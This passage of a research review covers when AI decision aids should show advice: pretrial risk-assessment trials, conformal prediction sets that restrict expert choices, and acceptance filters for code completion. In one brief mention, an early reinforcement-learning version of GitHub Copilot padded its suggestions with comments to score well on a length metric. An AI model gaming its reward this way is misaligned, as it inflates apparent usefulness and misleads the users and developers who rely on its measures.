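Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 points, from 70% to 75.5%. If seeing it never made the judge disagree where they would otherwise have agreed, the judge accepted fewer than a fifth of the recommendations that conflicted with their own view. The judge set cash bail about equally often with and without the recommendation, but for somewhat different people.

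These changes did not significantly reduce errors, either overall or in any group by race or sex. The recommendations alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions. The comparison of total errors is less certain. In the group without the assessment, the judge set bail against the recommendation for 9.4% of defendants (the third row). The judge could have been right about all of them or none, depending on how many would have offended, so on this group's data alone, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range of about 19 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both groups and the defendants' recorded features. They conclude that the judge is preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed violation. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an openly available language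 model given the same information, also recommended too much bail.

They then used a doubly robust method to learn when the judge should see the assessment. The policy shows it only when a defendant has the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. Only 303 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, so the policy would hide the assessment in most hearings. Compared with never showing it, the policy lowers the error rate by only 1 percentage point. If the judge grants signature bonds to about half of these high-risk defendants, the standard error is also around 1 point, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. They call their results an illustration of the method, not the final analysis of the trial.

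*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it wasn't. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime didn't differ significantly (28% with the assessment and 27% without it), and neither did time in jail or measures of racial fairness.

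Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a perfect policy for showing advice could hardly have reduced crime. This also limits what Ben-Michael and colleagues' error rate can measure, because the rate counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped them. They acknowledge that a definition based on what would happen under each decision would need stronger assumptions.

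Before these results were available, the county announced that it would print the assessment for eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Because the advice is then always shown in these cases, later records have no comparison group without it. The weak effect is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from their review that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

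### When people react to the policy itself

A judge who sees a score in half of all hearings may treat it differently from one who sees it every time. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the Dane County design overlooks this possibility. For example, a judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time.

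In one of their models, the probability that the judge follows a conflicting recommendation is $b+as$, where $s$ is the share of past cases with a score. If $b=0.2$ and $a=0.4$, the judge follows 40% of conflicting recommendations when half the cases have scores and 60% when every case does. If following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants with cash bail by 10 points, each score raises the chance of cash bail by an average of 4 points in the first case and 6 in the second. A trial that shows scores in half the cases would therefore underestimate the effect of always showing them by a third.

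Raji and Liu also model a judge who can respond to only a limited number of high-risk warnings. In that model, the trial overestimates the effect. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that a score in one case influenced later cases. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores at half, so it could not detect an effect of changing that share. When they applied their first model to the trial data, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These results come from simulations and depend on the reactions the researchers assumed.

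Noti and Chen's scarcity effect is the opposite of the effect in their first model. If judges also responded more strongly to rarer advice, a trial that showed scores on half the cases would overstate the effect of always showing them and understate judges' response under a policy that rarely does. Raji and Liu recommend also randomising between decision-makers, so that some judges see scores often and others rarely. This requires many judges, but they report that the Dane County data they used came from only one.

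The people affected by the decisions may also react to a new policy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings such as lending, where a decision-maker publishes a model, applicants respond to it, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. If people react in this way, a log collected before the policy changed describes a different population from the one the new policy faces.

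### Randomising every decision

A micro-randomised trial randomly chooses what to display at each decision, so each person contributes many comparisons. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) describes the main use of these trials, which is in health apps that choose when to send a prompt. Buçinca and colleagues collected similar training data, although their software randomised help by blocks of questions.

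*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the design to AI feedback. Students in a psychotherapy class practised with an AI simulation whenever they chose. After each session, the software picked one of four follow-ups with equal probability: students reflected on either the whole session or individual remarks, with or without AI feedback. An advice policy with several displays could use the same design. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides sample-size calculations for trials with several options and a yes-or-no result, such as whether a decision was correct.

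These trials estimate the immediate effect of each display, averaged over the help that people were randomly assigned before it. That is enough to evaluate a policy based only on the current decision, but not one that holds back advice now to keep the user's attention for later, because most people in the trial will have had a different history of advice than the policy would give them.

In principle, a designer could estimate a new policy's value using only the people whose whole sequence of displays happened to match it. With two equally likely displays, about one person in 1,000 matches over 10 decisions, and one in a million over 20. Outcome models can make up for some of the missing data, but they have to predict how people's attention and trust change over time. For long sequences, it may be simpler to assign whole policies to different people at random and compare the results.

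## Restricting experts to a set of candidate answers

All the policies so far leave people free to reject what the AI shows them, so the result depends on acceptance rates that are hard to estimate. Another design avoids this problem by removing the answers that the AI rates as unlikely and making the expert choose among the rest. For example, a doctor who would normally consider 20 skin conditions might see only three. She can't overrule the AI by choosing a different condition, so she doesn't have to decide when to trust it, but she still uses her judgement to choose among the three.

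Straitouri, Wang and colleagues developed this design in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) and compared it to aircraft systems that restrict a pilot's choices. The remaining answers form a prediction set. If the set leaves out the right answer, the doctor will be wrong, so the designer has to control how often that happens.

### How conformal prediction builds the set

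Conformal prediction uses held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model. Suppose a designer has 99 of them and wants the set to contain the right answer 95% of the time:

1. For each held-out case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.92.
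3. For a new patient, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those that score 0.92 or less. These are the answers with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model gives eczema a probability of 0.60, psoriasis 0.25, ringworm 0.10 and melanoma 0.05, the set contains the first three. Sets are usually small when one answer has most of the probability and larger when it is spread over several.

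The 95% figure comes from a simple argument about ranks. The new patient's true condition has a score too. If the patient comes from the same population as the held-out cases, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 95. With $m$ held-out cases and a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. If no two scores are equal, the set $C(X)$ contains the true answer $Y$ with probability

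$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1}$$

This probability is the coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, although the sets must be larger if the model is poor. The guaranteed coverage is an average over the held-out samples the designer might have drawn. With a single sample of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points, and with 999 by about 0.7. The guarantee can fail if the population changes, for example because a clinic starts treating older patients.

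### Coverage against difficulty

An expert who has to choose from the set is right only if the set contains the right answer and she then picks it. Her accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by her accuracy when the right answer is available:

| Coverage | Correct choices when the right answer is in the set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no restriction) | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 88% | 83.6% |
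| 80% | 97% | 77.6% |

Smaller sets make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often. At 95% coverage, the restriction helps if the expert picks the right answer more than 79% of the time when the set includes it. At 80% coverage, she has to pick it about 94% of the time.

If every set includes at least the model's top-ranked answer, the designer can set the threshold for including other answers anywhere between two extremes. Sets that contain only the top-ranked answer leave every decision to the model, and sets that contain every answer leave every decision to the expert. Because both extremes are available, a designer who finds the best threshold will get results at least as good, on average, as those of the model or the expert alone.

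When the set contains only one answer, the model makes the decision, even if a person clicks the button. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, most of the gain came from automating the cases on which the AI was confident. Some of the gain from making experts choose from a set may also come from automating such cases.

### Searching for the best threshold

With $m$ held-out cases, there are only $m$ different thresholds to compare. The difficulty is to predict how accurately the expert would choose from each set. In the 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues estimate this from the expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer to cases of each type when she works alone. They assume that removing some answers doesn't change her relative preferences among the others. If $C_{yy'}$ is the share of cases with true answer $y$ in which she would say $y'$, her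 chance of being right with a set $S$ that contains $y$ is

$$\frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y'\in S}C_{yy'}}$$

Suppose an expert looks at pictures of cats and says "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "horse" 10%. If the set of candidate answers leaves out "horse", her predicted accuracy rises to 70/90, or 78%.

The researchers applied this method to photographs from ten categories, which people working alone classified correctly 94.7% of the time. Three classifiers were right on 92.8% to 96.4% of them. With prediction sets from these classifiers, the expert's accuracy was 98.7% to 99.0%. With sets that always contained the same number of answers, it was at most 98.0%.

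However, the researchers tested the system only on simulated experts, which followed the same formula as the search, so part of the gain was built in. As a check, they changed the simulation so that removing wrong answers helped only when the right answer was the only one left. The expert still benefited, because accurate classifiers often produce sets that contain only the right answer, in which case the classifier makes the decision.

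### Learning the threshold from real choices

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) use a bandit algorithm to choose the threshold, so they don't need a formula for the expert's behaviour. The algorithm tries different thresholds on real cases and records whether people answer correctly. It learns about many thresholds from one answer, whereas an ordinary bandit would have to test each threshold separately.

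It can do so because of an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. If a person picks the right answer from a set, she would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. If she misses it, she would also have missed it in any larger set. Take a photograph of a bear:

- If she picks "bear", she would also have been right with every smaller set that includes "bear", and wrong with every smaller set that doesn't.
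- If she picks "dog" although "bear" was available, she would also have been wrong with every larger set.
- If "bear" was missing, she would have been wrong with every smaller set too. This follows without the assumption.

The bandit starts with the middle threshold, so each answer settles about half of the remaining ones. With 120 thresholds, about seven answers are enough to get one result for each, where an ordinary bandit would need 120. It then discards the thresholds that are clearly worse and starts again. Over $t$ cases, out of a planned total of $T$, the expected number of extra errors compared with always using the best threshold is at most of the order

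$$\sqrt{t\,\log m\,\log T}$$

For an ordinary bandit of the same type, $m$ takes the place of $\log m$.

Researchers can't test counterfactual monotonicity directly, because the same person can't judge a photograph for the first time with two different sets of answers. They can test a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with smaller sets, as long as these contain the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found this pattern on all but the easiest images. They also scrambled the recorded results so that the assumption would fail more often. Even when they scrambled the results for every image, accuracy under the threshold chosen by one version of their bandit was only 3.8% below the best possible.

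Like Modiste, the bandit has to learn the right answer after each case, so it suits the design stage better than everyday use.

### Forced choice against freedom to leave the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then ran a study in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers. Participants classified 1,200 photographs, blurred with visual noise, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and knife. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%. The researchers set aside 120 photographs for calibration. For each of the others, they collected answers for every candidate set that any threshold could produce, so they could simulate different bandit algorithms using people's actual answers.

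In the strict version of the system, people had to choose from the set. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but also offered "Other", which let them pick any remaining category. If the set was empty, both versions allowed any answer.

People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of competitive thresholds. A rational person who knew how reliable the sets were could not have lost accuracy by being allowed to answer outside them, so these participants evidently weren't good at telling when to do so.

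The researchers explain the result by noting that, in the lenient version, people found a right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison favours forced choice too much, because some of those wrong answers were inside the set and the strict version would still have allowed them. The difference in overall accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this explanation.

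The study also supports learning from real choices. The thresholds the new bandits found led to higher accuracy than the threshold from the 2022 search, which relied on the formula.

### The best set may leave out the likeliest answer

A conformal set adds answers in order of the model's confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best set may not follow this order. In a medical version of the paper's example, a patient has condition A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. The doctor never confuses B with C, but she mistakes each of them for A 40% of the time. When the condition is A, she is equally likely to name any of the three.

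| Set | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three sets. The best set leaves out the most likely condition because that condition confuses the doctor.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large version of the problem in a reasonable time. Guaranteeing a set within a fixed factor of the best is also NP-hard, for any factor smaller than the number of possible answers.

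They therefore propose a greedy method. It combines the model's probabilities $f_y(x)$ with the expert's confusion matrix to estimate the accuracy of a set:

$$\hat g(S\mid x)=\sum_{y\in S}f_y(x)\,\frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y'\in S}C_{yy'}}$$

The method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the answer that raises this estimate most or, if every remaining answer would lower it, the one that lowers it least. It does this first with only the model's top answer available, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the set with the highest estimate. That estimate is never lower than the estimate for a conformal set based on the same ranking of answers.

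They tested the method on the same noisy photographs, with a simulated person based on real people's confusion matrices:

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy method improves on the best conformal sets by at most 1.4 points, and it was given the exact formula that generated the simulated answers. That gain could disappear with real people, whose behaviour the formula only approximates. Most of the improvement over experts working alone comes from using a well-chosen set, whether greedy or conformal.

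Higher average accuracy can also mask serious harm to some patients. With the set {B, C}, every patient who has condition A gets a wrong diagnosis. Out of 100 patients, 40 have A, and the doctor alone would have diagnosed about 13 of them correctly. The restriction corrects 24 errors among the other patients but causes about 13 new ones among those with A.

### Errors by people who would have been right alone

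Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call such errors counterfactual harm, meaning that a person who would have been right alone is wrong because she used the system. Ordinary advice also causes this harm, as in the colorectal study, but those clinicians could have kept their first answer. An expert who must choose from a set cannot give the right answer if the set omits it.

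Under counterfactual monotonicity, a set never harms someone if it contains the right answer. The average harm is then

$$H=P\big(\text{the person alone is right, and the set leaves out the right answer}\big)$$

A hospital can estimate this before anyone uses the system by running the model on old cases that doctors decided unaided and counting how often the set would have left out a doctor's correct answer.

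For example, the expert who gets 75 of 100 cases right alone gets 83.6 right with sets that have 95% coverage. The sets leave out the right answer in five cases. If she would have been right alone in three of those, the harm is 3%, and the net gain of 8.6 correct answers is 11.6 corrected errors minus three new ones.

If monotonicity holds only on average, the harm could be much greater. The expert alone makes 23 errors on the 95 cases where the set contains the right answer. With the set she makes no more than 23, but some could be on cases she would have got right alone. From the old records alone, a hospital could therefore conclude only that the harm is between 3% and 26%. This range is often wide, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, but results from people using the sets can narrow it. In this example, the expert makes 11.4 errors with the sets on those 95 cases, so the harm can't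 exceed 14.4%.

To limit harm, a designer chooses a cap and uses only thresholds that meet it. With $n$ old records, of which $k$ show harm at a given threshold, the rule is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\text{cap}$$

With 1,000 records and a 1% cap, the threshold may cause harm in at most nine records. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the expected harm to a new case is then at most 1%.

The researchers tested the rule on real choices from the study of 2,751 people and on simulated choices with five classifiers. Every threshold that restricted people's choices caused some harm. In the simulations, a cap of 1% ruled out the most accurate thresholds, so a designer who wants to protect people's correct answers has to accept lower average accuracy. The cap also treats all errors as equally bad and limits only average harm, so one group of patients could still suffer most of it.

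### Narrowing the choice of actions

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that in a sequence of decisions, good advice can leave people worse off if they follow only some of it. Restricting the available actions prevents people from ignoring the AI altogether, although they can still choose poorly among the actions that remain. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this approach with a firefighting game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

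The game takes place in a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and fire from the others may spread to neighbouring tiles. An AI agent trained on the game gives every action a value, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The player may choose any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the values are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.70 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, she can choose between the first two. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, she can choose any burning tile, and when it is 0, she almost always has to take the action the AI rated highest.

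The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who each played 10 games with various values of $\varepsilon$. At the best value, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing freely and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so these percentages are reductions in tiles burned. If a person playing freely would lose 50 tiles, a player with the system would lose about 35 and the AI alone about 36.

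Nearly all the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the AI. The small lead over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it was measured at the best of many settings, and selecting the best tends to exaggerate a difference. The AI could see the full state of the game. In a real fire, an officer may know things the AI doesn't, such as which crews are exhausted, so a person could contribute more.

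Finding the best $\varepsilon$ is another bandit problem. The system adds a small random boost to the value of every action except the best, so that the average reward changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. A search can then test a few widely spaced values, discard the ranges that do badly, and test more values in the rest. On the recorded games, this method found a good $\varepsilon$ with fewer games than testing 100 evenly spaced values.

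The evidence that the search works comes from the experiment rather than the proof. The proof limits how much the reward can change per unit of $\varepsilon$, but with the game's settings that limit is over 1.5 million, whereas the search used a limit of 150.

### Sets that people may ignore

A prediction set can also serve as optional advice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered randomised trial. Participants did one of three tasks: identifying objects photographed from awkward angles, naming the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some worked alone, while others saw either the model's top three answers or a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. All participants could choose any answer.

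| Task | Possible answers | Model's top answer right | Top three contain the right answer | Conformal set contains the right answer | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given the top three answers in all three tasks, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the size of the set as information about uncertainty. But conformal sets were also smaller on average, so people had fewer wrong suggestions to consider, and the trial doesn't separate the two explanations.

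People who used the sets were not always faster than those who worked alone. Participants had 20 practice examples, knew how often the sets contained the right answer, and saw the correct answer after each response. People may use sets less well without such feedback.

The trial doesn't contradict the finding in favour of forced choice, because its participants were free to answer outside the set. It also had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show whether optional sets are better than an ordinary recommendation.

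The closest evidence from professionals concerns a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which the tool improved diagnoses by physicians and nurses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

### When the expert knows more than the model

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question whether prediction sets suit human decisions. A set doesn't show how likely each answer is. The skin-condition set looks the same whether eczema has a probability of 0.60 or 0.35, although a doctor might treat the patient immediately in the first case and order a test in the second. Calibrated probabilities would let her weigh the risks herself, but the best way to choose from a set is undefined. According to work that Hullman and colleagues cite, sets are ideal for someone who wants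 the best result in the worst case, but many decisions call for a different approach.

Coverage is also easy to misread because it is an average over all patients. If a tenth of patients have rarer skin types, sets with 95% coverage overall might contain the right answer for 98% of patients with common skin types but only 68% of those with rarer ones. None of these percentages is the probability that a particular patient's set is right. Some versions of conformal prediction guarantee coverage for each group, but they need more data.

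Some errors can also be much more harmful than others. In the earlier example, the set leaves out melanoma because its probability is only 5%. A doctor might still want to rule it out, since missing a melanoma is much worse than sending a patient with eczema for an unnecessary test. She may also have information that the model wasn't given. If the patient mentions that the mole has changed quickly, melanoma may become the most likely diagnosis, but she couldn't choose it if she were restricted to the set.

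The research on forced choice partly answers this criticism, though most of it is older. The 2023 bandit picks the threshold under which people are most accurate in practice, so it doesn't need a theory of how they should use a set. This answers the objection about undefined use if accuracy is the goal, but not when some errors are worse than others. Both the 2022 paper and the paper on counterfactual harm leave errors of unequal severity to future work. A designer could keep melanoma in every set, but that would make every choice a little harder.

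Experts can still use what they know to choose within the set. De Toni and colleagues argue that complementarity may not be worth pursuing unless experts have information that the model lacks. If experts often knew better than the model, the search would also tend to produce larger sets. But the same threshold applies to every case, so it can't be adjusted for the patient with the changing mole.

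The evidence against letting experts choose outside the set comes from online participants who classified everyday objects. They saw the same pictures as the classifier, so they had little extra information to help them decide when to leave the set. A fairer test would give doctors the patient's history, give the model only the image, and compare requiring doctors to choose from the set with letting them choose outside it. Straitouri and colleagues accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. The expert would then still have to judge when to distrust the AI, though perhaps only in rare cases.

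## Filters for code suggestions and clinical alerts

Code editors already use selective advice. When a programmer pauses, a tool such as GitHub Copilot predicts the next piece of code and shows it in grey at the cursor. She can accept it with one key or keep typing. Programmers reject most suggestions, and each rejected one still takes time and disrupts their concentration.

### When a suggestion is worth reading

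Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when showing a suggestion saves time. Let $V$ be the time the programmer needs to check it and $L$ the time she spends waiting for it. If she accepts it, she spends a time $E$ editing it, and if she rejects it, she spends a time $W$ writing the code herself. If she accepts with probability $p$, the suggestion saves time on average only if

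$$p>\frac{V+L}{W-E}$$

If checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 30 and editing an accepted suggestion takes 10, with no wait for the suggestion to appear, the threshold for showing it is a 20% chance that the programmer will accept it. Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, had used the same kind of threshold in LookOut.

The researchers could not estimate these times well enough to use the rule directly. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore predicted only $p$ and hid suggestions for which it was low.

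The data came from 535 Copilot users, mostly engineers and researchers at Microsoft, who wrote Python over two weeks and saw about 169,000 suggestions. The model's inputs included the programmer's last five responses, the surrounding code, the suggestion's length and Copilot's own confidence. For programmers it had not seen in training, the model correctly predicted whether they would accept a suggestion 81% of the time, compared with about 78% for always predicting rejection. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

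The filter works in two stages to save computation. A first model looks only at the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If she has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, it can stop Copilot from generating another. In less clear cases, Copilot generates a suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it. The designer sets the thresholds so that the programmer would have rejected a chosen share of the hidden suggestions, such as 95%.

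Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on past sessions. The last two columns follow from their results:

| Filter | Suggestions hidden | Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost | Acceptance rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| Cautious | 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 28% |
| Aggressive | 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 38% |

The paper gives a rate of 45.6% for the aggressive filter and describes that figure as a likely overestimate. The formula subtracts the lost suggestions as if they were 4.6% of the accepted ones, but they are 4.6% of all suggestions, or a fifth of the accepted ones. The 91.3% is also less impressive than it seems, because hiding suggestions at random would have scored 77.5%.

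The programmer's state of mind may matter more than anything recorded in these logs. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised the model's accuracy from 62% to 84%. Some of that gain may come from hindsight, since the programmers already knew how they had responded.

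### Training the model to stay silent

The code editor Cursor took a different approach, which Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described with two colleagues at the company. Instead of adding a filter, they retrained Tab, the model that makes the suggestions, so that it would make fewer bad ones. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is then

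$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model earns more by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Tab varies its suggestions partly at random, and each update makes the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. The updates need data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next training step. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. As with a bandit, users sometimes get worse results because the system is exploring.

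Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so almost all of the drop would be in rejected suggestions. But Cursor published no sample size, margin of error, or evidence on whether programmers worked faster.

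### Tests in other editors

Randomised tests at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, give a less favourable picture. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested a filter that hides finished suggestions and a trigger that decides whether to generate one at all. These are relative changes compared with users who didn't have the model being tested:

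| Model tested | Users | Acceptance rate | Share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −13.9% |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −2.4% |

The filters raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, but users seem to have got less of their code from the tool. The share of code that came from the tool fell in all three cases. None of these falls is statistically significant by itself, but the smaller fall in the much larger trigger test is significant. A filter can raise the acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions.

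De Moor and colleagues set their trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of generated suggestions fell by only 13.8%, because users changed how they worked and created more occasions for suggestions. A replay of old logs, like the one Mozannar and colleagues used, can't detect this change in behavior.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a larger gain from a filter that uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but not the code itself. After they introduced it, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But even if users would have rejected every blocked suggestion, filtering alone would have raised the rate only to about 28%, so the rest of the increase must have another cause. The nine regular users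 may have grown used to the tool or moved on to different tasks, or they may have responded more readily to rarer suggestions, as Noti and Chen's scarcity effect would predict. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so it can't separate these explanations.

Filters also bias their own training data, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased records for new ones. The problem may be worse for models that rely on a person's history. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted responses in 66,329 company records with 97.3% accuracy, and the programmer's past acceptance rate was among the two most important inputs. A filter built on that model could stop showing suggestions to a programmer who had rejected several poor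 ones, and would then collect no evidence that she would accept better ones. Jiang and colleagues tested their model only on recorded data.

### Acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness

Acceptance is easy to record because every keypress leaves a log entry. But a programmer may accept code that is wrong or that saves her almost no time.

Suppose a short suggestion takes 2 seconds to check and saves 3 when accepted, while a long one takes 8 seconds to check and saves 60. The time-saving rule would show the short one only if the chance of acceptance is above 67%, and the long one only if it is above 13%. If programmers accept 60% of the short suggestions and 20% of the long ones, a filter with a fixed threshold of 25% shows the short ones, which waste an average of 0.2 seconds each, and hides the long ones, which would save an average of 4 seconds each.

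Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own acceptance model. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used the model to rate how likely programmers were to accept each version. When the programmer had already written a line or more of the solution, the model often rated a fragment highest. In over 60 problems, the top-rated version ended within the first fifth of the solution, and in at least 40 it was only the first token, a word or part of one. The researchers had trained the model only on Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short.

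According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot's suggestions for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple ones. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Measuring length led an early version trained by reinforcement learning to pad its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added penalties for them.

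The acceptance rate for code suggestions can be considerably lower when it counts only those that users keep. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions but later deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of those, which lowers the rate to 49.1%.

Acceptance rates can also rank models in the wrong order. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 243 people on coding tasks with help from different models or none. People accepted 9% of inline suggestions from the smaller of two CodeLlama models and 5% from the larger. Yet people with the larger model finished tasks 64 seconds faster on average than people with no AI, while those with the smaller one were 10 seconds slower. Both the difference in acceptance (p = 0.19) and the 64-second gain (p = 0.12) could be due to chance,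 and the times also include people who used the models through a chat window. The stronger finding is that people's preferences among the models did not reliably predict how fast they worked.

Another experiment tested whether frequent acceptance means careful use. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 55 students write a program with an assistant that sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counts down when the program should count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the wrong lines (a correlation of 0.73), but they did not pass more tests (−0.10). Part of the first correlation is automatic, since someone who accepts everything will accept the errors too. For the same reason, a policy rewarded for acceptance would score highest with such a student, despite the accepted errors.

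Rejected suggestions can also be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds the programmer of a function's name but gets the details wrong. She rejects it and types the right version, so the suggestion is logged as a failure.

Programmers' own estimates of how much time they save may be wrong. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they were faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026) summarises a February 2026 follow-up that found a much smaller slowdown among newly recruited developers, though METR called this very weak evidence. Both studies concern AI tools in general, so they don't show whether filtering would have helped. To find out, a company that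 makes a code editor would have to assign filters at random and measure finished, working code.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns clinicians about problems such as drug allergies and dangerous combinations of medicines. Clinicians override a warning when they continue with the order despite it. Alert fatigue leads to more overrides. According to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, it also leads clinicians to dismiss alerts by habit instead of considering each one.

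Clinicians ignore or override a very high share of alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites a range of 49% to 96%. For drug-allergy alerts, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study by Topaz and colleagues that found an override rate of 86.3% and an increase over time.

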